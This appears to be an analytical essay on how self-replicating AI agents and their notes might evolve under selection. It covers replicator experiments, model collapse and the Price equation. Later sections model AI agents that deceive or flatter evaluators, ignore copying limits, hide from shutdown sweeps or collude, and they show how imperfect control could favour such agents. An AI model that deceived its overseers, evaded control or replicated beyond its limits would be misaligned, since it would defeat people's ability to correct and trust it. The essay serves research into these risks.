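| Way of reproducing | What the child inherits | Source of heritable change | Cost of one copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Reproduces but can't evolve |
| Text genome | A program that trains the child | Slips when the parent writes out the program | Training a tiny model | Selected parts improve and the rest drifts |
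| Mutated weights | The weights, slightly altered | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Meltdown, freezing or a small improvement |
| Teaching | A program and part of the parent's knowledge | Slips in writing | Days of computing | Program nearly exact, knowledge partial |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One short training run | Not tested |

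Copying the weights file needed no new experiment, because exact copies have no differences to select between. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further.

### A program that trains its own successor

The text genome is a short program that a model has learned by heart. One generation takes three steps:

1. The surrounding software prompts the parent with the words "Let there be life!", and the parent writes out the program.
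2. The software runs the program, which sets up a new, untrained model.
3. The program trains the new model on the program's own text until the model can write it from memory.

The text serves both as instructions and as material to copy, as in von Neumann's scheme. Mutations arise during writing because the software samples each character from the model's probabilities and sometimes picks a wrong one. The software also confines each organism to its own folder so that offspring can't simply copy the parent's weights.

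The simplest version had a program of 1,791 bytes and a model of about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each model. Of these 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies, which implies about one error per 5,400 bytes, a rate comparable to that of an RNA virus. The other 17 failed because nearly every byte was working code.

Those failures made it impossible to see whether offspring inherit mutations, so Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.". All 20 of its offspring carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

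A coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this first program. Hintze then described the task to other models. Five of nine flagship models wrote a program whose offspring also reproduced, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that ran locally in compressed form, the largest with 30 billion parameters, did.

### Selection on copying

Hintze built a replicator that copied badly to see whether selection could improve it. Its training settings came from 48 comment lines, called genes, that each nudged a setting up or down. The program skipped any gene line it couldn't read, so a mutation in a gene shifted a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. Only 5.5% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

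Each generation had 100 organisms, and each organism could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training its own model took C trillion and producing each offspring took another trillion, so an organism made 40 − C offspring, rounded down. The software pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 organisms at random, whether or not they worked. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion operations, which left enough for 24 offspring. At a 5.5% rate of exact copying, about 1.3 of them would be exact copies, barely above the one per parent that a population needs to avoid shrinking. In the next three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce.

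The population recovered. By generation 16, 92% of offspring were exact copies, and an average organism left about 20 of them. The error rate per byte had fallen roughly 35-fold.

Two mutations account for the gain. Each deleted the line break between two genes, and the program skipped the merged line, so both genes stopped working. Losing one pair of genes made the model slightly wider and raised exact copies from 2 in 24 to 12 in 21. Losing the other raised the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights, and brought exact copies to 21 in 25. All 88 working organisms in the last generation descended from an organism with both mutations. Selection spread this damage because it happened to improve copying. This was a single population with plenty of room to improve, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a better copier would improve.

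An earlier run from the same ancestor ended in extinction. Hintze had chosen parents in proportion to how little computation their training used, without checking whether their offspring worked. One mutant with badly damaged genes barely trained its model. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Under the budget rule, the same mutant could have made at most 40 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24, which isn't enough to crowd out the rest. The extinction resulted from the artificial way of choosing parents. A person who ranked agents by how many copies they launched per hour would repeat the mistake, but in an unsupervised population a sterile agent has no descendants.

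### What a lineage keeps and what it loses

These programs contained little beyond what they needed to copy themselves, whereas an agent's record also holds knowledge and skills. Hintze therefore gave three lineages extra content. To follow them for hundreds of generations, the software kept only one organism per generation, replacing each parent with the best of several offspring, even if that offspring was worse than the parent.

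One lineage carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce as a comment. Selection favoured accurate copying that used little computation, and the lineage cut the computation per copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing its attention layer, which relates each character to earlier ones. Selection did not favour keeping the story intact. The story lost its title, "answer" became "answe", and two deletions cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. The deletions also reduced the computation needed for every later copy, so selection may have favoured them. This pressure would be weaker in a real agent, because copying notes takes very little computation compared with copying a weights file. But long notes take time to read, so an agent that dropped them might work faster.

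A second lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers, and its program trained the model to answer them. Selection again rewarded only copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had changed, mostly in the question, and the model answered 84 questions correctly. If lines kept changing at that rate, half of them would have changed after about 690 steps.

In the third lineage, selection acted on the extra content itself. The program carried 64 letters that control a simulated catcher, which must catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. The catcher has a blind spot between its sensors, so a good controller has to remember what it saw a moment before. The first controller handled 47.5% of the trials correctly, and no controller without memory can exceed 77.5%. The lineage passed 77.5% within eight steps and had a perfect controller at step 107.

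The program succeeded because its mutations fell mainly where they could help. Its training routine gave the new model eight versions of the program, each with about one in 16 controller letters changed at random. The model's predictions therefore became uncertain for those letters but not for the rest. On average, an offspring differed from its parent in about four controller letters, while four in five offspring matched the parent everywhere else. Similarly, some disease-causing bacteria have a few genes that mutate much faster than the others. An agent that revised its notes but copied its code exactly would also confine its changes to one part of itself.

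Even in this experiment, the parts that didn't affect the score decayed. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed for copying, but this didn't affect selection. At step 97, the routine that varied the controller damaged itself and could no longer write three of its twelve letters. The lineage still reached a perfect score ten steps later, but it had lost some of its ability to adapt to a new task.

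### Random changes to the weights

Retraining a model every generation is slow. Another design avoids this by treating the weights as the genome. The parent model writes a program that loads its own weights, changes a few at random, and saves the result as the child. An error in the program affects only that round of copying, because the child inherits the weights but writes its own program.

Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. Each population had 100 organisms with 10,761 weights each. The task was again to catch blocks, and each additional correct trial made an organism 20% more likely to become a parent. At the start, the controller handled half the trials correctly, and about 90% of organisms could reproduce.

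| Chance that a given weight changes | Average changes per copy | Populations extinct, of 100 | Organisms able to reproduce at the end | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 75 | Few populations left | 57% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 12 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | None reported | 61% | 60% |
| 3 in a million | 0.03 | None reported | 75% | 57% |

Many of the populations melted down, as Lynch and colleagues' theory predicts for small populations without recombination. The ability to reproduce declined even at the lowest mutation rate, at which only about one copy in 30 had any change. Code made up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that the weights produced, so most changes that affected the text affected the code. Mutations occurred in weights regardless of what those weights did. The lineage that perfected its controller had avoided this by varying only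 the controller.

Twelve populations at the highest rate stopped mutating altogether. Each independently came to write "#0" near the start of the instruction that changes the weights. In Python, "#" turns the rest of a line into a comment, so the program now copied the weights exactly. A lineage that never mutates has no defective children, which is a large advantage when a typical copy has one change. Not mutating did not harm these lineages, because the task and the software around them stayed the same throughout, unlike the login procedures in the earlier example.

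Hintze then gave a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent, and all 80 further populations died out. This is weaker evidence of meltdown than it seems, because the rule alone removed nearly every child at the lowest mutation rate, where about 97 in 100 are identical to their parent. At the highest rate the rule removed only about a third, and meltdown is the likelier cause of extinction there.

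### Teaching a child what the parent knows

A program of a few thousand bytes can't store a useful model's knowledge. Hintze therefore tried having a parent model teach its offspring, using Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest real language models. The parent writes a large body of text without a prompt, and a new model with random weights trains to match the parent's probabilities for each next word in that text. At intervals, the new model also trains on the genome, a 14,258-byte program that runs the process. Qwen3-0.6B is too small to write such a program, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to recite one.

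With two billion tokens of text, the child wrote 11 exact copies of the program in 16 attempts, and two more that were inexact but would have worked. It inherited much less of its parent's knowledge.

| Measure | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the parent's margin over guessing, seven benchmarks | 100% | 36% |
| Facts answered, of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy Python functions written correctly | 81% | 39% |
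| Medium Python functions | 64% | 14% |
| Hard Python functions | 34% | 0% |

The child kept half of the facts its parent was most confident in and a quarter of the others. It agreed with its parent most often on the kind of text the parent generates without a prompt, and least often on answers to questions. The difference between program and knowledge came from training, not selection. The child was trained on the exact text of the program, but it learned the parent's knowledge only where the parent's samples happened to include it.

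More text would help, though nobody knows how much. Two billion tokens is about 1/18,000 of what Qwen's developers used. One curve fitted to the results levels off at 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits equally well. Teaching each child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a high-end gaming card. Hintze estimates that teaching 100 children with five times as much text would take one such gaming card about four and a half years.

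The experiment also did not produce a working lineage. Hintze trained one grandchild on the 100 million tokens that the genome specified, and none of its offspring worked. A child trained on the same small amount had failed in the same way.

An agent that can read its own weights has little reason to reproduce by teaching, because it can copy them. Teaching matters more for an agent built on a hosted model, which can obtain the model's answers but not its weights.

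### Model collapse

Further generations would probably lose more. Since 2023, researchers have studied a similar loss, called model collapse, in models trained on text from earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, on real text. Perplexity was 34 after training on real text and 20 to 28 points higher after training on generated text. Performance declined only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of the original text and trained for longer.

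*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match those rolls. The new die can never show a 2. The chance of missing a given face in ten rolls is (5/6)^10, or 16%, so on average about one of the six faces disappears in the first round.

The arithmetic is the same as for a neutral mutation under drift. If an outcome has probability q, a sample of M misses it with probability (1 − q)^M. An outcome expected to appear once in the sample is missing about 37% of the time, and after that it can't return. Over enough rounds only one outcome remains. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency.

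Repeated sampling can eliminate rare outcomes long before it leaves only one. According to *Position* (2025), a paper about how loosely researchers use the term model collapse, the expected number of rounds until one outcome remains is proportional to D × H, where D is the number of samples per round and H is the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. For N equally likely outcomes, H is ln N. With a billion samples per round, complete collapse would take on the order of billions of rounds, but an outcome expected to appear only once in those billion samples could vanish in the first round. In a lineage of agents, the early losses would be obscure facts and unusual skills, which few tests cover.

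Real models also lose information through imperfect learning, which larger samples don't prevent. Shumailov and colleagues note that a model may be unable to represent the data exactly and that training may not find the best weights.

#### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these experiments discarded the old data. They trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Errors on unseen stories grew with every round when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals.

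They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit straight-line relationships. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so after n rounds the error is n times the first model's. With accumulation, the nth round's data is only 1/n of the pile, so the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/n². The total can't exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error. If the data set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, the added error shrinks as 1/n, and the total keeps rising slowly.

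| Rounds | Replace the data | Growing data set, latest output only | Keep everything (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

*Squared error as a multiple of the first model's.*

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test with an image generator, errors still rose slowly even though they kept the real data, and small details such as glasses disappeared from the faces it drew. *Collapse or Thrive* later confirmed for three kinds of model that replacing all the data causes collapse and that accumulation can contain it, but *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays the decline. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data aren't enough, and calculates that models need more human data than earlier work implied.

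A lineage that reproduces by teaching would have trouble following this advice. At about four bytes per token, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would fill some 144 terabytes, while the model's file takes up a gigabyte or two. Keeping the ancestor would take far less storage than keeping its training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) suggests that this could work. It finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if its sources are stable. Children who all learn from one unchanged ancestor would each lose something once, whereas losses would compound in a chain where each child learns from its parent.

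### Copying the weights and training them further

In the mode that Hintze didn't test, a child receives an exact copy of its parent's weights, then trains on a set of texts that it also inherits and can change. This produces heritable variation without training each model from scratch. Of the five modes, it is also the most similar to the self-patching agents described earlier, because offspring inherit what their parents learned. Nobody has run it with selection over many generations, but several 2026 experiments trained models repeatedly on their own output.

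Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model through five rounds. In each round, the current model answered 3,000 questions and then trained on its answers. Its score on a separate test barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its accuracy on the fifth of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80%. An agent that used confidence to decide which of its notes to trust would therefore make more mistakes.

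Training on one's own output need not cause this overconfidence. If p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and the answers are fair samples from p, the average push that training gives to the weights is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In evolutionary terms, only drift remains. Sumit and colleagues traced the overconfidence to two habits of the usual procedure, which trains on each answer twice and excludes unlikely words when sampling. With both removed, the variety of the model's answers stayed constant for four rounds, though they ran that version only once.

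Code models did far worse in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026). Four models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters trained for five rounds on programs they had written, and all four scored lower at the end than at the start. The table shows the scores of one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder, on two sets of programming problems.

| Programs used for training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
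| None (starting score) | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| All of the model's programs | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Only programs that compile | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| The quarter that the model rated best | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Filtering reduced the decline in most cases but never prevented it. The compile check raised the share of training programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. When the model judged its own programs, only 32% of those it chose ran, no better than with no filter, and its ratings rose as its programs got worse. Song and colleagues prove that a reviewer has no effect on training if it gives the same score to everything the model tends to write. In the earlier model of faults and repairs, such an agent's repair rate has fallen to zero while it rates its own work more highly.

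Two differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Each round in Song and colleagues' study had 3,000 training steps, about eight times as many as in the question-answering study, and a program has more places for errors than a short answer. How much an agent trains on its own output may therefore matter as much as whether it does.

A better judge can help preserve structure in text that passes from one generation of models to the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations. Each generation started from the same original weights and trained on the previous generation's text, so only the text carried changes forward. Rare forms disappeared first. A measure of how systematically sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31. The structure survived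 when a larger model kept the 70% of passages that did best on comprehension tests, but not when the researchers kept a random 70%. The larger model was not part of the chain and didn't change as the text did, much like the fixed tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Training texts can also carry faults that no reader would spot. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from output unrelated to that trait. In one experiment, a model passed on its preference for owls through unrelated data, but only when both models came from the same original. Two lineages with a common ancestor would meet that condition, so a fault in one could reach the other through texts that look harmless. Xie and Hu list the persistence of such traits over several rounds as an open question.

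The texts may even compete with one another. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let language models exchange messages, and prompts emerged that make any model receiving them reply with something similar. If a lineage inherits its training texts, such passages could make up a growing share of them, whether or not they help the agent.

None of the lineages in these experiments could detect or repair its own defects, which is the experiments' largest gap. The organisms that evolved over many generations were tiny models, some with only about 10,000 parameters, and they had no way to correct a defect. A capable agent could test a child before releasing it, keep its parent's weights, or read its own code and notice that a stray "#" had disabled a line. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator in Hintze's experiments had 27 billion parameters,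 45 times as many as the model in the teaching experiment, so breeding such agents by teaching isn't feasible for now. Copying their weights and fine-tuning them would take far less computation.

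## Which faults selection removes and which it leaves

A lineage that can't find its own defects depends on selection to remove them. The argument that selection will do so has five premises:

- Descendants inherit the fault.
- The fault lowers the number of copies that go on to reproduce.
- Versions without the fault exist and compete with the faulty ones.
- The population is large enough that chance doesn't outweigh the difference.
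- New faults arrive more slowly than selection removes old ones.

Bacteria usually meet all five conditions when a mutation disables the enzyme that copies their DNA. The defect is heritable and fatal, such mutations are rare, and billions of sound cells compete for the same food. In a population of AI agents, any of these conditions can fail.

### Inheritance, sound rivals and numbers

Selection can't reduce crashes that come from full disks on host machines, because copies don't inherit the machine. If the crashes came from a script that never deletes its temporary files, copies would inherit the script and selection could act on it.

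Faults can also pass between agents that aren't parent and offspring. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection needs only some resemblance between one version of an AI and the next, whether it comes from copying, imitation or reused training data. In this sense, agents that read each other's notes inherit from one another, and a fault can spread even though it reduces copying. Suppose a false lesson reduces the number of copies its carriers make by a tenth, but every hundred carriers also pass it to 15 unrelated agents per generation. While the lesson is rare, its share of the population grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.15, or about 1.035, each generation.

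Selection also needs sound agents to replace faulty ones, so it can't remove a defect that every agent shares. The population may shrink or die out, but selection can't improve it until some copy differs.

Even where sound agents exist, selection lowers the faulty agents' share before it lowers their number. In the earlier example, each sound agent leaves two viable copies and each faulty one leaves 1.8. Starting from one of each, twenty generations produce about 1,050,000 sound agents and 127,000 faulty ones, so the faulty share falls from 50% to 11% even as the number of faulty agents grows. That number falls only when agents run out of machines and begin to displace one another.

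The population that matters for selection may be much smaller than the number of running agents. By the 1/N rule, where N is the size of that population, chance outweighs selection when a fault lowers copying by much less than 1/N. A developer who keeps ten versions and builds the next generation from them has a population of ten, even if customers run a million copies of each. A fault that made a version 5% less likely to become a parent could easily spread by luck.

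### Faults that help a record copy itself

Faults can speed up copying, as they did in an experiment by Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and mixed it with nucleotides and the enzyme that copies it. After a set time they moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They repeated this 74 times, allowing less time as the experiment went on, so strands that finished copying sooner made up more of each sample. Within a few transfers the RNA could no longer infect bacteria, and by the last it had lost 83% of its genome.

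Qβ's genome includes the genes for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the genome. Outside the laboratory, a strand without those genes dies out. In the tubes, the researchers supplied the enzyme and the RNA never had to infect anything, so the genes only slowed copying. Normal selection therefore removed almost everything that made the RNA a virus.

An agent's record could shrink for the same reason. If every host machine comes with a good installer, an agent can lose its own installer without leaving fewer copies. It could also lose knowledge that customers value but that isn't needed for copying, much as one of Hintze's lineages lost part of the story it carried.

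Simulated replicators also tend to get shorter, but selection doesn't always favour faster copying. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, began with a hand-designed program that copied other programs with occasional errors. Short parasites appeared almost at once and spread because they took less time to copy. The replicators became shorter too, but they also evolved a way to slow copying down, which reduced the parasites' advantage.

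Parasites also appeared in Tierra, the ecologist Tom Ray's system in which programs compete for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how short, fast programs spread first, followed by parasites that couldn't copy themselves and relied on other programs to do it. Whether a fault reduces copying therefore depends partly on the other agents around. An agent that had lost its installer might still spread among agents that would install anything on request.

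### The Price equation with changes between generations

The Price equation can show whether new faults arrive faster than selection removes old ones. The simple form given earlier assumes that offspring are the same as their parents. The full form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × δ),

where z is any trait, here the number of faults an agent has, and Δz̄ is the change in its average over one generation. An agent's relative fitness, w, is its number of viable copies divided by the population's average, and δ is the average difference between its copies and itself. The covariance measures the effect of selection. The last term, an average across the population, measures the effect of everything that changes a record between parent and offspring, including copying errors, edits and repairs.

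Suppose half the agents have no faults and half have ten, so the average is five. The fault-free agents have a relative fitness of 1.1 and the faulty ones 0.9. Fault-free agents then produce 55% of the next generation and faulty ones 45%, which lowers the average to 4.5. But if self-patching adds 0.7 faults to each copy, the average rises to 5.2, higher than it was at the start, even though faulty agents leave fewer copies than fault-free ones.

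Selection also weakens as the agents become more alike. Each fault in this example lowers relative fitness by 0.02, so the covariance is −0.02 times the variance in the number of faults. The variance starts at 25, which gives the drop of 0.5. If every copy gains exactly 0.7 faults, the better half gradually takes over and the variance shrinks towards zero, until selection no longer offsets the new faults.

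If faults instead occur at random, averaging 0.7 per copy, they keep creating differences for selection to act on. The average number of faults stops rising when the variance reaches 35, because selection then removes 0.02 × 35 = 0.7 faults per copy, as many as copying adds. Independent faults have a variance equal to their mean, so the average agent would then have 35 faults, as the earlier formula U/s also gives. Only about one agent in 1.6 × 10^15 would be free of faults, so holding that average would take a huge population. In any realistic population, Muller's ratchet would push the average higher.

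Repairs can make the last term negative, and the number of faults then falls even if selection has no effect. This happens in the fault-and-repair model when a lineage has more faults than its stable level but fewer than the tipping point.

### When self-designing agents improve

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) applies this mathematics to AI systems that design their own successors. He starts with the case in which the trait is fitness itself. The covariance is then the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which can't be negative. This result is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. If half the agents leave 2 copies and half leave 1.8, the average rises from 1.9 to about 1.905 in one generation. Without mutation, it keeps rising until only the fitter type is left.

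Self-designing agents change too much between generations for the theorem to apply. Harris therefore models all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors and a lineage never returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the computing power that people give to its descendants, but the mathematics would be the same if agents obtained that power themselves.

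Fitness does not have to rise in this model. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs a single successor that is always a little less fit, so fitness can fall towards zero. Every generation has only one kind of program, so the covariance is zero and the decline comes entirely from the changes between parent and offspring. Harris calls the example counterintuitive, because it is hard to see why an AI would design worse successors. The agents that compressed their notes until the notes were useless, or made their code harder to extend, show that AIs can do this unintentionally.

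#### Judging a program by its descendants

When programs have several possible successors, the long-run winner depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over an indefinitely long time. A lineage that alternately triples and stays level has an exponent of √3, or about 1.73. After twenty generations it has about 59,000 descendants, while a lineage that multiplies steadily by 1.8 has about 127,000, even though the first grows faster in its best generations.

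Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because a program's exponent already reflects the best its descendants can do. If a branch's exponent is below that of the whole population, its share shrinks to nothing, however well it did at first. Conversely, a program that looks poor now may have the descendants that last, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

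#### Locked copies

Harris then finds two conditions under which average fitness must converge to its maximum, f*. Fitness must have an upper limit, f*, among the programs the population can reach, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and from then on produces only copies of itself.

The proof compares the growth rates of two groups. Suppose f* is 2 and η is 5%, and the first group is the locked programs with a fitness above 1.95, while the second is all the others. The second group can't multiply by more than 1.95 per generation. Some of its programs have a fitness of 1.95 or less. The rest are unlocked programs that lose at least 5% of their offspring to the first group, so what remains in the second group multiplies by at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

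A locked line with a fitness of 1.98 gains on lines below the cutoff by at least 1.5% each generation, which compounds to nearly a hundredfold in 300 generations and four-millionfold in 1,000. The same reasoning works for any cutoff closer to 2, so the average fitness must approach 2.

Exact file copying is an easy way to make locked copies, and twelve of Hintze's populations in effect locked themselves when they switched off their own mutation. But the guarantee requires every program, including those that have edited their own copying routine, to have at least the minimum chance of keeping an exact copy. If that chance falls with each generation, the guarantee can fail.

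Harris's model also tracks expected proportions, so it leaves out drift. In a small population, chance could destroy the only locked copy of the best version. Without an upper limit on fitness, agents of very low fitness can remain a large share of the population, even with locking. The model does not let agents communicate or merge their code, as real agents could.

The theorem guarantees high fitness, but people may want something else. Harris shows that if average usefulness to people is a continuous, bounded function of fitness, it converges to its value at maximum fitness, which may be low. If a single badly behaved program could cause a catastrophe, even a tiny, shrinking share of such programs might be too many.

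#### Deception that earns copies

Harris applies the theorem to agents that people judge partly on appearances. An agent's fitness is the sum of the contributions of real ability and of deceiving its evaluators, and its copies inherit the two independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum. If ability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.4, agents with the maximum of both have a fitness of 1.9, while the most capable honest agents have 1.5. The number of these honest agents relative to the deceivers then falls by more than 90% within ten generations.

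Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. He grants that agents might still learn to exploit the tests, but they would gain nothing by misleading human evaluators. Deceiving people would then be selectively neutral, and selection does not remove neutral traits. Whether the agents kept any honesty they started with would depend on how well their edits preserved it.

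### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks expects competition between companies and governments to make selfish AI agents the most successful. He bases this on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster. Companies will give their agents different restrictions, and on this account losing a moral restriction raises an agent's fitness. An agent that must not get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will often do better, and rivals will copy it.

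Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions don't predict which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient because people decide which dogs reproduce. AI systems are likewise domesticated as long as people choose which ones to release and copy. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed it for lethality. They also don't extend their reassurance to AI systems that go feral, their term for reproducing without supervision.

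Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They are less reassured by the breeder case, because selecting AI for cognitive ability could also make it better at escaping control, whereas breeding cattle for milk doesn't make them harder to fence in.

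The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) summarises the warning that imperfect control selects for agents that evade it. Suppose one agent in a million can hide, and each sweep shuts down 99% of ordinary agents but only half of those that can hide. Each sweep then multiplies the ratio of hiders to others by 50, so after four sweeps hiders outnumber the rest by about six to one.

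Boudry wrote a commentary on their paper for the same journal, *PNAS*. The longer essay behind it, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because chess skill doesn't help a program copy itself or break into computers, while developers now want agents that can write and run code. Boudry's stronger argument is that a trait spreads only if it brings more copies, and AI companies respond to deceptive models by retraining them.

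In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders of dogs and crops always worked this way, without knowing anything about genes.

Whether selection removes a rare fault depends on how developers test for it. Suppose a fault shows up in one task out of 10,000, and developers discard any agent that fails during a test of 1,000 tasks. The test catches about 10% of faulty agents. If developers use fresh tasks in every generation, the faulty line loses about a tenth of its copies each time, and after 30 generations its ratio to sound agents has fallen by about 95%. If they reuse the same 1,000 tasks, an agent that passes once will probably keep passing, as will its descendants, so selection leaves the fault in place. Fresh tests support Boudry's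 side, unless the failure is so serious that even one before the faulty line is gone would be too many.

Boudry and Müller's group also disagree about deception. Boudry says that apparent deception in language models mostly comes from continuing a story in which deception makes sense, and that a model's future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. A Darwinian explanation would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Harris's model describes conditions under which they would, without requiring any intention to deceive.

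Whether selection removes deceivers depends on how often evaluators catch them. If a deceptive agent makes 10% more copies than an honest one when it goes unnoticed and no copies when it is caught, deceivers spread unless evaluators catch more than about 9% of them per generation. Nobody has measured the copying advantage or the catch rate for real AI systems.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each deployment for the parts of an evolutionary process. They would ask whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memory or code persist, whether it can vary them, what selects among the variants, and what outside resources it can reach. They also want developers to keep ancestry records for prompts, memories, tools and model changes. These records could help people trace a fault that selection had not removed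 by showing which other agents had inherited it.

### Lost honesty and lost goals

Which faults selection removes depends on whether people or the agents themselves control reproduction.

| Fault | People choose which agents to copy | Agents copy themselves unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Can't install a copy of itself | Neutral if people do the installing | Purged |
| Wrong exchange rate in its notes | Purged if a test covers it | Neutral unless customers' payments fund copies |
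| Flatters its evaluators | Favoured if their opinions decide | Neutral if nobody evaluates it |
| Ignores its limit on copying | Purged if a test reveals it | Favoured |
| Neglects its original goal | Purged if people measure progress on the goal | Favoured if the goal takes resources from copying |

An agent can also lose a desirable habit without any selection among agents. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave language models mathematics problems that they could solve with a coding tool or by reasoning alone. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool reduced the reward by 0.7 units, and reasoning alone reduced it by 0.2. The agents first worked through up to five easy problems, with the results added to their prompts, and then took a test of hard ones. On an easy problem that an agent could solve either way,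 its net reward was 1 unit without the tool and 0.5 with it.

A small model trained to use the tool used it on 57% of the hard problems at the start and on 17% after five easy problems. Its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59% to 45%. The same model without that training fell only from 55% to 50%, so the trained version ended up worse. The scores varied from round to round, but tool use and accuracy ended lower in all four models tested.

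Nobody copied these agents, so the change belongs to the last term of the Price equation. Copies would start out with the bad habit only if they inherited the record of results. Selection might then work against the habit or favor it, depending on the share of hard problems. At the prices in the experiment, the trained model's average profit on a hard problem fell from about 2.47 units to 1.97, so if profit funded copying, selection would work against the habit wherever most problems were hard. If tool use fell as much on easy problems, where skipping the tool saves money, the habit would raise average profit once fewer than about 29% of problems were hard.

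Han and colleagues also tested whether bad behaviour spreads between agents. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and all could see what the others had done and earned. In one version, colluders gained 20% if at least four took part and lost 20% otherwise, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Training against collusion lowered the collusion rate from 77% to 57% with one method and to 36% with another. Collusion then rose over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. The behaviour spread by example, so shutting down the agent that started it wouldn't remove it from the others.

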